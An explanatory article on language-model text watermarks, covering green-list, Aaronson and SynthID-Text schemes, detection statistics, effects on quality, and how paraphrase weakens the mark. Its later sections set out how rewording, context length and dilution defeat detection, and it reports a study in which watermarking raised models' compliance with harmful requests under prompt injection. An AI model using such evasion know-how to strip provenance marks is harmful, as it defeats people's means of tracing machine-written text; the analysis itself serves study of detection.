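# Text watermarks that survive paraphrase and translation, and their cost in quality

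## How a text watermark is written and read

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output and that the holder of a secret key can later test for. The text reads normally, and the pattern lies in which word the model chose at the many points where several would have worked. Its purpose is to let someone check whether a passage probably came from a particular company's model. Google has watermarked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic has watermarked text from its new Claude models since August 2026, and OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT text in the European Union that October.

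A text watermark does its job badly if paraphrasing or translation removes it, and people will prefer a model without a watermark if it makes the text worse. Researchers have been trying to avoid both problems since about 2022, and how far they can succeed is still disputed.

### Where the mark goes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its vocabulary typically has 50,000 or more. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by giving token k the probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i, where l_i is the logit of token i. The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

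The watermark acts on the random draw that picks each word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that starts "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey" with little difference to the reader, and ordinarily a random number decides between them. With a watermark, a number computed from a secret key and the last few words decides or tilts the choice. The choices still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the computation and check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of from a die. The game plays the same, but a person who knows pi and has a record of the moves can work out where they came from.

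The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the procedure as a chain of steps. The key and the recent tokens determine a seed, the seed is used to generate a pseudorandom score for each candidate token, and sampling then favors candidates with good scores. Schemes differ mostly in the last step.

### The green-list scheme

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that is easiest to understand, and a lot of later work builds on it. The software follows these steps for each new token.

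1. It takes the preceding token, or the last few, and hashes them together with the key. A hash function returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses this number to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
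4. It applies the softmax formula to the changed logits and draws the token as usual.

The split between green and red tokens changes with the preceding tokens, so no word is always green. "Grey" may be green after one word and red after another, and a reader will not notice the model favouring it. The parameter δ multiplies the odds of every green token against every red one by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If two words each had a 50% chance of being chosen and only one is green, the green one now has an 88% chance.

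Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a cruder rule that bans red tokens altogether. This watermark is very easy to detect: if half the vocabulary is green, someone writing T tokens without knowing the rule has only a 1/2^T chance of using no red ones. But the ban damages the text. The word after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama", and the model could not write it whenever it was on the red list. They therefore introduced the softer rule with δ.

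To read the mark, the detector takes a text and the key, rebuilds the green list at each position from the tokens just before it, and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt, even though the probabilities the model used depended on the prompt. This matters because a person who pastes an answer into an essay will leave the prompt out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who devised a related scheme at OpenAI in 2022, regards detecting the mark without the prompt as the main technical problem his scheme solved. He explains in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the mark favours certain runs of tokens in a way that does not depend on the prompt.

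If the rule for making the lists were public, anyone could run the detector, but anyone could also see which tokens to swap to evade it. The lists therefore depend on a secret key. Even then, if each list depends on only the one preceding token, an attacker can infer some of the lists by collecting a lot of output and tabulating which words follow which suspiciously often. Using more preceding tokens makes that table impractically large, but a single changed token then disrupts more of the lists after it.

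Without the key, it is hard to establish even whether a model's text is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to do this for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is marked. The test asks the model to copy a sentence ending in a run of digits and then choose one of four words. If a key is in use, the favoured word should shift with the digits. Ten set-ups found no such shift. A redesigned test found one in Fable but not in two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread across the digits, which made the result inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of similar size. In favour of a watermark, one of the two Claude models acquired such a shift after Anthropic began marking it.

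### From a count to a verdict

Suppose the writer knew nothing of the key. Each token is then green with probability γ, whatever the writer had in mind, because the key made the split at random. Score a green token as 1 and a red one as 0. The score of a single token has mean γ and variance γ − γ², which is γ(1 − γ). For T independent tokens the means and variances add up, so the number of green tokens G has mean γT and standard deviation √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector reports how many standard deviations the count lies above its mean:

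z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would be expected to have 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Roughly one unmarked text in 90,000 scores that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 would pass, so this text counts as marked.

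A longer watermarked text gets a higher z because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of T. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, z is 0.3 × √T, which gives 2.1 for 50 tokens and 8.5 for 800. One in sixty unmarked texts would score 2.1 or higher.

The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but tokens in real text are not fully independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times contains thirty green tokens that all result from one random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore advise counting each repeated run of tokens only once.

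A detector's false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags, and its detection rate is the share of marked texts that it finds. Raising the threshold lowers both. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model, OPT-1.3B, continue about 500 news articles by 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector found 98.4% of the continuations at a threshold of 4 and 97.8% at a threshold of 5. With a weaker push, δ = 1, the same change in threshold cut the detection rate from 76.7% to 50.4%. None of these runs produced a false positive, but 500 texts are too few to reliably reveal the rate of 3 in 100,000 calculated above.

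A detection rate is useful only alongside a false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Detection is therefore best measured at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported OpenAI's own figures for its scheme, textGrain, measured this way. On psychology content, the detector found about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and about 95% of passages twice as long. The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the use. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says 1% is probably too high for education or spam filtering. At that rate, a university that tested 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 100 students.

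### Free words and forced words

A watermark can only be written where there is a choice of wording, and entropy measures how much choice there is at a given point. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the options, in bits. Two equally likely words give one bit. If one word has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the writer has effectively no choice.

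The green-list rule affects the two cases quite differently. At the free choice, δ = 2 raised the green word from 50% to 88%. At the forced one, if the likely word is red and the unlikely one green, the same push lowers the likely word from 99% to 93%. If the likely word had started at 99.9%, it would have stayed above 99%. Forced words therefore mostly come out as they should, but because the push rarely changes them, they give the detector almost no evidence. Anthropic's example of a forced word is "Mathematica", which has to come next in the title of Newton's *Principia*.

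Low entropy caused almost all the misses in the experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A continuation of an article about the Bee Gees, where the model was free to invent, scored z = 12.7. An ice hockey report full of fixed time stamps scored 2.4. A news story that the model reproduced nearly word for word from its training data scored −1.1, because the words were the human author's. The detector missed none of the three quarters of texts with the highest entropy.

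The length of text needed for detection therefore depends on the kind of text. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. Anthropic expects the mark to be generally weaker in program code because code often has to be exact, whereas Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy in variable names, spacing and the order of terms. Both could be right if code carries less of the mark per line but files are long.

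Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out the limit of detection as texts grow long. Let n be the number of tokens, ε the share of them that still carry the mark after editing, and Δ the room for choice, defined as one minus the probability of the likeliest token. For textGrain in its basic form, no test can find the mark if εΔ shrinks faster than 1/√n. If it shrinks more slowly, adding up the token scores is enough. As with z, the evidence, here about nεΔ, has to stand out against chance variation of about √n. Leaving constants aside, εΔ has to be around 1/100 or more at 10,000 tokens. Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme needs less room for choice, since on an unedited text Δ has to exceed only about 1/n. But every scheme needs some. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watermarks in the Sand* that if a prompt has exactly one good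 answer, nobody can mark that answer.

### Metadata and style detectors

People often confuse watermarks with attached metadata. When Claude produces an image file, Anthropic's software adds a Content Credential, a cryptographically signed note in the file that follows the C2PA industry standard. The signature makes the note hard to fake. However, a screenshot or a conversion to another format can strip it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and a paragraph copied out of a chat window has no file to hold a note. A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it stays with the text when someone copies it. OpenAI uses both methods together for images and audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

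The other is the style detector, such as the commercial service Pangram, which has no key and looks for habits of phrasing. Anthropic mentions the model's fondness for the word "quietly". A style detector needs no cooperation from the company behind the model, and it can catch text from models that carry no mark. When academic colleagues ask Aaronson how to spot AI-written coursework, he mostly sends them to Pangram. But a style detector has no calculation like the one for z, where the randomness came from the key, so the chance of a false alarm did not depend on how people write. Zhang and colleagues argue that only such deliberate randomness allows a bound on false positives. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines two error rates. For a style detector, someone has to estimate them using samples of human writing, and the next writer may not resemble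 the sample. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that several detectors of the time were biased against non-native English speakers.

A watermark indicates only that the model chose many of the words. If Claude translates a letter that a human wrote, the translation carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word in it.

### Words and meanings

The methods described so far depend on exact tokens. "The committee postponed the vote" and "The panel put off its decision" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no words, so a green-list detector cannot connect them. Some researchers have therefore tried to tie the watermark to meaning, which requires representing meaning in a form that software can compare.

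A neural network can turn a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that defines an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training makes sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. A sentence and its paraphrase should have similar embeddings, and a good multilingual network would put a French translation near them too. A watermarking scheme can then compute its key, or the mark itself, from the embedding. Aaronson reports that marking at the level of embeddings seems to work, though without theoretical guarantees.

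### The question, stated exactly

A watermark can be tested at a fixed false-positive rate and text length, say 1% and 300 tokens. One measure is whether the detector still finds most marked texts after someone rewords them, or another system translates them without the key, while keeping the meaning. The other is whether the marked texts, before any rewording or translation, were as good as what the model would have written without a mark.

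It is hard to make a text watermark that survives translation, raises few false alarms and preserves quality all at once. A detector that flags every text survives any translation and doesn't affect quality, but it also flags all unmarked text. A model could ignore the user's request and tell one of a few odd stories known to the key holder. Any faithful translation would preserve that mark, with almost no false alarms, but nobody would use the model. Current watermarks keep false alarms low and aim to preserve quality, but they survive editing poorly. OpenAI's detection rate falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists five requirements for marking techniques. They include robustness, which covers "resilience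 to editing", but not the quality of the marked text.

Whether a watermark survives may also depend on who rewords the text. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, and strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the text's quality. A student who runs an essay through a translation program once poses a much easier test than someone who uses a second model to help keep altering the text for as long as it takes.

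## What it means for a watermark to leave quality unharmed

When people claim that a watermark does no harm to a text, they can mean any of four things:

- Readers notice no difference.
- Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, do not fall.
- The scheme is distortion-free: averaged over random keys, the marked model gives each output the same probability as the unmarked one.
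- The scheme is undetectable: no efficient test without the key can tell marked from unmarked output, even after many queries.

Claims about readers and benchmarks rest on measurement, so they cover only the texts, people and questions tested. A watermark can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. Readers comparing travel tips would not notice if it made the model get one more sum in fifty wrong, and an arithmetic benchmark would not detect gloomier sentences. Distortion-freeness and undetectability are mathematical properties that a researcher can prove for every model at once.

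Undetectability is the strongest of the four. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines it roughly as a game. An adversary sends the model any prompts it likes, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and then guesses whether the model is marked. The scheme is undetectable if no adversary with realistic computing power does noticeably better than a coin toss. Users therefore cannot see the text get worse, or measure a drop with a benchmark, because anyone who could would win the game. Distortion-freeness is a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over keys, whereas everyone who uses a deployed model gets text marked with the key the company picked.

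### A push of δ = 2

The green-list scheme is not distortion-free, because averaged over keys it moves probability from likely words to unlikely ones. When the next word is nearly forced and δ = 2, as already seen, a wrong word at 1% rises to about 7% if it is green and the right word is red. If the colours are the other way round, it drops to 0.14%, and if both words have the same colour, it stays at 1%. With half the vocabulary green, these four colourings are about equally likely, so the wrong word's average over keys is (7 + 0.14 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 2.3%, more than double its original probability. When two words are equally likely to begin with, by contrast, each still averages 50%.

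This matters most where a text has many forced words and one mistake ruins it, as in a computer program. If a program has 100 forced points like the one above, the watermark lowers the chance of getting them all right from 37% to 10%. If the model were 99.99% sure at each point, the chance would fall only from 99.0% to 97.6%, so the damage depends heavily on the model's confidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe their scheme's impact on text quality as negligible, but this is a claim about measured quality and can hold for news prose without holding for code. *Watermarks Without Verification* cites a study in which a watermark of this biased kind, applied at every token, lowered the share of generated programs that passed their tests. Restricting the watermark to high-entropy tokens reversed most of the loss.

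### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness. For each candidate token i, the key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number r_i between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for token i.

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" 0.3, and the key yields r = 0.5 for "grey". The score for "grey" is 0.5^(1/0.7), or 0.37. If "overcast" has r = 0.6, its score is 0.6^(1/0.3), or 0.18, so "grey" is chosen. "Overcast" would need an r above 0.74 to be chosen instead.

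Over all keys, "grey" wins exactly 70% of the time. Its score is below x when r is below x^0.7, which happens with probability x^0.7. For "overcast" the probability is x^0.3. To get the chance that "grey" wins, multiply the density of its score at x by the chance that "overcast" scored lower, and add up over all x:

∫₀¹ 0.7x^(−0.3) · x^0.3 dx = ∫₀¹ 0.7 dx = 0.7

The powers of x cancel. They cancel with any number of tokens, because the probabilities in the exponents always add up to 1.

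The detector recomputes r for each token in the text. In unmarked text r averages 0.5. In marked text, a token to which the model gave probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.59 for "grey", 0.77 for "overcast" and 0.503 for a word at 99%. Forced words therefore add almost no evidence, as in the green-list scheme, but here the watermark does not harm them.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

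Google uses SynthID-Text for Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.
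3. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's own probabilities, where m is the number of rounds. A likely token will usually enter several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, with fresh scores, until one token remains.

Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion, so practical software calculates each round's effect on the whole vocabulary instead of drawing the candidates.

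One round shows why the probabilities stay the same on average. Take "grey" at 0.7 and "overcast" at 0.3 again. Two random candidates are both "grey" 49% of the time, one of each 42% of the time, and both "overcast" 9% of the time. If "grey" has score 1 and "overcast" has score 0, "grey" wins every mixed pair and is chosen 91% of the time. If the scores are reversed, it is chosen 49% of the time, and if they are equal, 70%. Equal scores are twice as likely as either of the other cases, so the average is (91 + 49 + 70 + 70)/4, or 70%. The winner has score 1 about 60% of the time, against 50% for a word chosen without the key, and the detector measures that surplus across all tokens and rounds.

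Putting three candidates into each match instead of two makes the mark stronger but changes each word's average probability across keys. "Grey" then gets 97.3% when the key favours it and 34.3% when the key favours "overcast", and its average across all keys falls to 67.9%. Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary configuration and offer it for cases where detection matters more than quality. Gemini uses two candidates per match.

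### One token, one response, many responses

A watermark can preserve the probability of each token and still change the probability of a whole text. Suppose the same four tokens appear twice in a response, and both times the model gives "grey" a 70% chance of coming next and "overcast" 30%. An unmarked model writes "grey" twice with probability 49%, "overcast" twice with 9%, and one of each with 42%. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and context are the same both times, so the r values are too, and the second choice always repeats the first. The probability of "grey" twice rises to 70%, "overcast" twice rises to 30%, and one of each never occurs. Averaged over keys, each word on its own still has the same probability as in the unmarked model.

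This is why researchers have disagreed about whether Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* that it is not. Their definition applies to the whole text returned by one query, and they show that the distortion is visible with prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies", where the same short contexts recur and the text repeats itself.

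Dathathri and colleagues adopt a simple repair called repeated context masking. The software records the contexts it has already used, and when one comes up again, it samples the next token without the watermark. With two candidates per match, this makes SynthID-Text distortion-free for a single response. Dathathri and colleagues count Aaronson's rule as distortion-free on the same terms if it uses the same masking. The record normally lasts for one response. Keeping it longer would extend the guarantee to several responses, but it would also leave more tokens unmarked and require more bookkeeping.

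Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by using a long list of random numbers as the key. The software works through the list from a random starting point, whatever the words are, so recurring phrases do no harm. But the list has to be long enough that different responses rarely reuse the same stretch, and detection takes longer as the list grows because the detector has to find the stretch that fits the text.

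Christ and colleagues go further and make the seed long enough that it practically never recurs. The software begins by sampling ordinarily and adds up −log₂ p for each token it picks, where p is the token's probability. This sum, the empirical entropy, measures how many random bits went into the text so far. Once the sum is large enough, the software uses the text so far as the seed for marking what follows. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the sum never reaches that threshold, so the answer stays unmarked and reveals nothing about the watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the mark is fragile, because changing one token in a block destroys the mark in the next block. Later schemes reduce this weakness by using pseudorandom codes, which tolerate some errors.

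The table sets out which probabilities each scheme leaves the same as in the unmarked model.

| Scheme | One token, averaged over keys | One response, averaged over keys | Many responses under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues | different | different | different |
| Aaronson's rule without masking | same | same only if no context recurs | different |
| SynthID-Text as used in Gemini | same | same | different |
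| Random list of Kuditipudi and colleagues | same | same | nearly the same until stretches of the list overlap |
| Growing seed of Christ and colleagues | no efficient test finds a difference | no efficient test finds a difference | no efficient test finds a difference |

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) states that every undetectable scheme is distortion-free. This holds only up to a difference too small or too well hidden for any efficient test to find, which is why Kuditipudi and colleagues speak of approximate equality. A distortion-free scheme can still be detectable. Anyone can ask a model the same question a hundred times and record what follows a given phrase, and under a fixed key the results may be heavily skewed toward one choice. The probes that Desyatirikov tried on Claude rely on this skew. In a run on the open model Qwen3-8B, changing the last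 digit before a choice of words moved the probability of the preferred word across a range of 0.91 with SynthID-Text on, compared with 0.10 with it off.

### The loss of variety

A reader will never notice the watermark's bias in a single answer, but may well notice it across several answers to the same prompt, because the key pushes all of them towards the same words. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text reduces variety between responses, though by less than Aaronson's rule does for the same detectability.

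Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, points to the supplement of their article, where they concede that this could lower the quality of systems that generate many responses and keep the best. Keyvan adds two cases. A writer who dislikes a suggestion and presses retry is more likely to get something similar. Someone who asks a question several times and treats agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence will see more agreement than the model's real confidence warrants.

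The size of the effect in everyday use is less clear. Keyvan cites a test by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and asked five times for a description of a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers began almost identically, with the writer's heart singing or dancing at the memory. The unmarked model produced three different openings. Five answers to one prompt illustrate the mechanism, but they are weak evidence of how often a user would run into it.

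### Tests with readers and benchmarks

Dathathri and colleagues tested the distortion-free setting of SynthID-Text on live Gemini traffic. They sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, about 20 million responses in all, and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. These rates are based only on the responses that users rated, not on all 20 million.

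They also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. For 3,000 questions, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the open model Gemma 7B side by side on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The raters showed no significant preference on any of the five. Benchmark scores did not change significantly either.

These reader and benchmark results are good, but they are close to what had already been proved for single responses. They mainly add reassurance that the software met the assumptions of the proof. Neither human test would have revealed a loss of variety across answers, since the raters compared one marked answer with one unmarked answer and Gemini's users rated answers one at a time.

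*Watermarks Without Verification* reports an independent test by Nemecek and colleagues that compared the effect of a watermark with the effect of changing the random seed. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, two open models each wrote one marked answer and two unmarked answers that differed only in the seed. If the watermark changes the text no more than a new seed does, the reader has lost nothing. Perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability, changed by −0.3% with the watermark on both models. Changing only the seed changed it by +1.5% on one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge that did not know which answer was marked preferred the marked one 50.1% of the time on Gemma-2-9B and 51.5% on Llama, with ties counted as half.

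The same test covered 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of marked programs passed, against 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, a loss of about three points, which is larger than chance would readily explain. A distortion-free scheme can still cause such a loss because its guarantee holds only on average over keys. Under any one key, it will favor the wrong choices in some recurring bits of code. If that is the cause, other keys should show gains as often as losses, and repeating the test with a dozen keys would settle the question.

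The watermark did not harm the prose, but it was hard to detect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a simple detector identified 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens and under 60% of those of 400. On code, detection was barely better than guessing, and between a quarter and a third of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark.

In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) applied four schemes to OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, and found that meaning survived but style changed. The average number of singular nouns per text fell from 35 to 26 with the green-list scheme, and adverbs rose from 6 to 13 with a scheme by Hu and colleagues that aims to be distortion-free. The share of texts with negative sentiment rose from 47% to 68% with a scheme that computes its key from the meaning of the preceding text.

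Some of this is probably real, particularly for the biased schemes. But the comparison has only one set of unmarked texts against four marked sets, with no second unmarked run to show how much such counts vary by chance. The scheme with the big swing in sentiment also produced the texts closest to the originals, with a distance of 127 word edits against 823 for the green list. It is hard to see how the smallest changes could make the sentiment so much more negative, unless a good part of the difference is noise.

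Fluency measures can also miss losses in quality. Guo and colleagues cite Singh and Zou (2023), who used a language model as a judge and found that some watermarks reduced coherence and depth in ways that did not show up in perplexity.

### Refusals and tool calls

In September 2026 several outlets reported that watermarks change how well models keep to their guardrails. They were reporting on Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, by Andrea Siposova, which tested SynthID-Text in its distortion-free configuration on six models. The paper examined whether a model still refused harmful requests, including under prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the material the model reads. It also examined whether an AI agent still called the right software tools with the right inputs.

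Both changed, and the effect depended on the model and the key. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall scores, so Siposova also counted churn, the share of cases in which the marked and unmarked runs behaved differently. Blanco (2026) gives some of the figures in *Watermarking IA*: under prompt injection, churn on Gemma-3-27b rose from 6.0% to 23.5%, and compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

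Churn alone is weak evidence of harm. Two ordinary runs with different seeds also disagree, and a model that refuses a different 5% of requests than before is no less safe. More tellingly, Lasso Security found that on some models the watermark caused more churn than a change in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The rise in compliance matters more than the churn, though "up to 12.5 points" is the worst case among several combinations.

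A distortion-free scheme can produce such a result because it preserves the model's probabilities only on average over keys, and a company deploys a single key. This is likely to happen at the first word of a reply. Chat software usually ends every request with the same few formatting tokens, so a scheme that hashes the last four tokens may well use the same seed to open every reply. Suppose the model opens with "Sure" 10% of the time and otherwise with a refusal. One tournament round that favours "Sure" raises it to 19%, and a second raises it to 34%. Two rounds against it lower it to 0.01%. The average over keys is still 10%, but a company whose key favours "Sure" would have a more compliant model on every such request. This would also explain Turrado's matching openings. If this is right, a company could easily address the problem by leaving the first few tokens unmarked, or by running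 the safety tests under the key that will go into service.

Desyatirikov cites an earlier study with similar results, by Verma and colleagues (2025), in which watermarking shifted alignment in different directions in different models. None of these experiments involved Claude or Gemini with their real keys.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

When Anthropic explained its watermark in August 2026, it stated that the method has no "practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs". Its support page adds that the mark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. These are claims about what readers notice. Anthropic backs them with Google's results for Gemini and with internal tests, which showed no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also argues that they should hold because the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which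 amounts to a claim of distortion-freeness. Anthropic calls the pattern undetectable "to the reader", which is a far weaker claim than undetectability as Christ and colleagues define it, where the adversary can run any efficient test on any number of responses.

In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer John Gruber (2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer would prefer one of them in a given place. Gruber accepts that a model has to trade quality against speed and cost, since all of these serve the user, but he finds it unacceptable to give up even "an iota" of clarity to hide clues in the text. That standard is stricter than requiring that readers not notice a difference, and only a mathematical guarantee could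 meet it.

Gruber is right about synonyms, and his argument works against a green-list scheme, which sometimes promotes a word that the model ranked lower. His article describes green and red lists and compares the watermark to a crooked coin. The argument is much weaker against a distortion-free scheme. If the model gives "leaped" 60% and "jumped" 40%, unmarked Claude already writes "jumped" four times in ten, because the draw is random and doesn't depend on nuance. Averaged over keys, a distortion-free watermark doesn't change those odds. To get the best word every time, Gruber would need a model that didn't draw at random, but then there would be no random choices in which to embed a watermark.

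Others gave Gruber this reply at the time, including the developer Daniel Jalkut, who argued that one can alter a random number generator without making its output less random. According to Keyvan, Gruber answered that he hoped this was true of Claude but thought it "highly unlikely". Keyvan sides with Gruber because of the loss of variety. That loss is a sound objection to the blanket claim that quality is unaffected, but it applies across many responses under one key, whereas Gruber had complained about word choice within a single text.

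Anthropic has not published the settings that determine whether even the single-text guarantee covers Claude. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that outsiders do not know which SynthID-Text configuration Claude uses or how strong the watermark is, and cannot compare Claude's output with and without it. Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by releasing matched samples of both kinds of output.

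## Why paraphrase weakens marks carried by word choice

The watermarks described so far consist of particular words in a particular order. Rewording a passage gradually replaces the model's words with others that match the key no more often than chance. The same watermark can therefore easily survive one kind of editing but be erased by another.

### Degrees of rewording

People who discuss whether a mark survives may have any of these in mind:

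1. **Copying.** The wording stays the same, though the passage may end up inside a longer document.
2. **Light editing.** Someone changes a few words, puts in synonyms or cuts a sentence.
3. **Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase.** Every sentence gets new wording, but the sentences keep their order and content.
4. **Rewriting of the whole document.** The writer merges, splits and reorders sentences, and often shortens the text.
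5. **Rewriting to remove the mark.** The writer suspects a watermark and works on the text until it is gone.

Even without paraphrase, copying a watermarked passage into a longer document can hide the mark. A passage of 150 tokens, 65% of them green where chance gives 50%, has a z-score of 3.7 on its own. In a 600-token document whose other 450 tokens were written by a person, the score falls to 1.8, because those tokens add chance variation but no surplus of green. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, deal with this by searching for the stretch of text with the highest score. This search needs a higher threshold, because testing many stretches makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

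A claim of robustness means little without the degree of rewording, the length of the text, the false-positive rate and how much of the text's quality the rewording kept. For example, *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that one rival scheme, at its recommended setting, detected every marked text but also flagged more than nine in ten unmarked ones. Leaving out quality can also mislead, because a "paraphrase" that drops half the content will remove much of the mark with it.

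### What rewording does to the score

In the earlier example, 130 of 200 tokens were green, where chance would give 100, so z was about 4.2. If rewording leaves both a word and the context that determines its green list intact at 30% of positions, those 60 positions are still 65% green, which gives 39 green tokens. The other 140 positions are now green half the time, which adds 70. The total is 109 and z is 9/7.1, or about 1.3, a score that one unmarked text in ten reaches.

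The mark is still there, but the surplus has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 4.5. Because z grows with the square root of the length, a detector working with a signal 0.3 times as strong would need about eleven times as much text (1/0.3²), or some 2,200 tokens, to get back to a z of 4.2. With 10% of positions intact, it would need a hundred times the original length.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues derive the same rule. When half the vocabulary is green, the length needed for a given z is (z/ε)², where ε is the relative excess of green tokens, 0.09 in this example. They conclude that paraphrase mainly increases the amount of text needed to find a watermark, rather than destroying it. This is correct but often of little help, because a student may hand in only one paraphrased essay. Paraphrasing can also shorten the text. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reword 600-token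 passages, it returned about 300 tokens on average, despite instructions to keep the length. Halving the length lowers z by a further 29%, even if the share of intact positions stays the same.

A strong mark can lose more of its signal before it becomes undetectable. The Bee Gees article mentioned earlier, with its z of 12.7, would still score 3.8 with 30% of positions intact. A company can therefore make a mark somewhat more robust by favouring green words more strongly, but with a green-list scheme this lowers the quality of the text.

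### The length of the context

A detector can read the mark at a position only if the word there and all the context words used to compute its seed survive. If an editor keeps a random 70% of the words, the detector can read 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the positions when the scheme uses one word of context. SynthID-Text uses four words of context, so five words in a row have to survive, and the share falls to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The table applies this calculation to the same 200-token text.

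| Context words used for the seed | Positions still readable | z, starting from 4.2 | Text needed to get back to 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed list) | 70% | 3.0 | 2 times as much |
| One | 49% | 2.1 | 4 times as much |
| Four | 17% | 0.7 | 35 times as much |

Real paraphrases often leave more of the mark readable than the table suggests, because the surviving words come in groups such as names, technical terms and stock phrases. If the 70% of words that remain form unbroken runs of ten, a four-word context makes only the first four words of each run unreadable, and 42% of positions stay readable. The table therefore fits scattered synonyms better than a light paraphrase. The table also makes OpenAI's figure of 17% detection after a quarter of the words change less surprising.

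Designers still use longer contexts because these make the lists harder for outsiders to work out. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried a compromise that takes the seed from only one of four context words, the one with the smallest hash value. If two of the four words disappear, the detector still gets the right seed about half the time, whereas a hash of all four would fail. The compromise survived paraphrase by GPT-3.5 better than the ordinary four-word hash did, but it made the text less varied.

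### One list for every position

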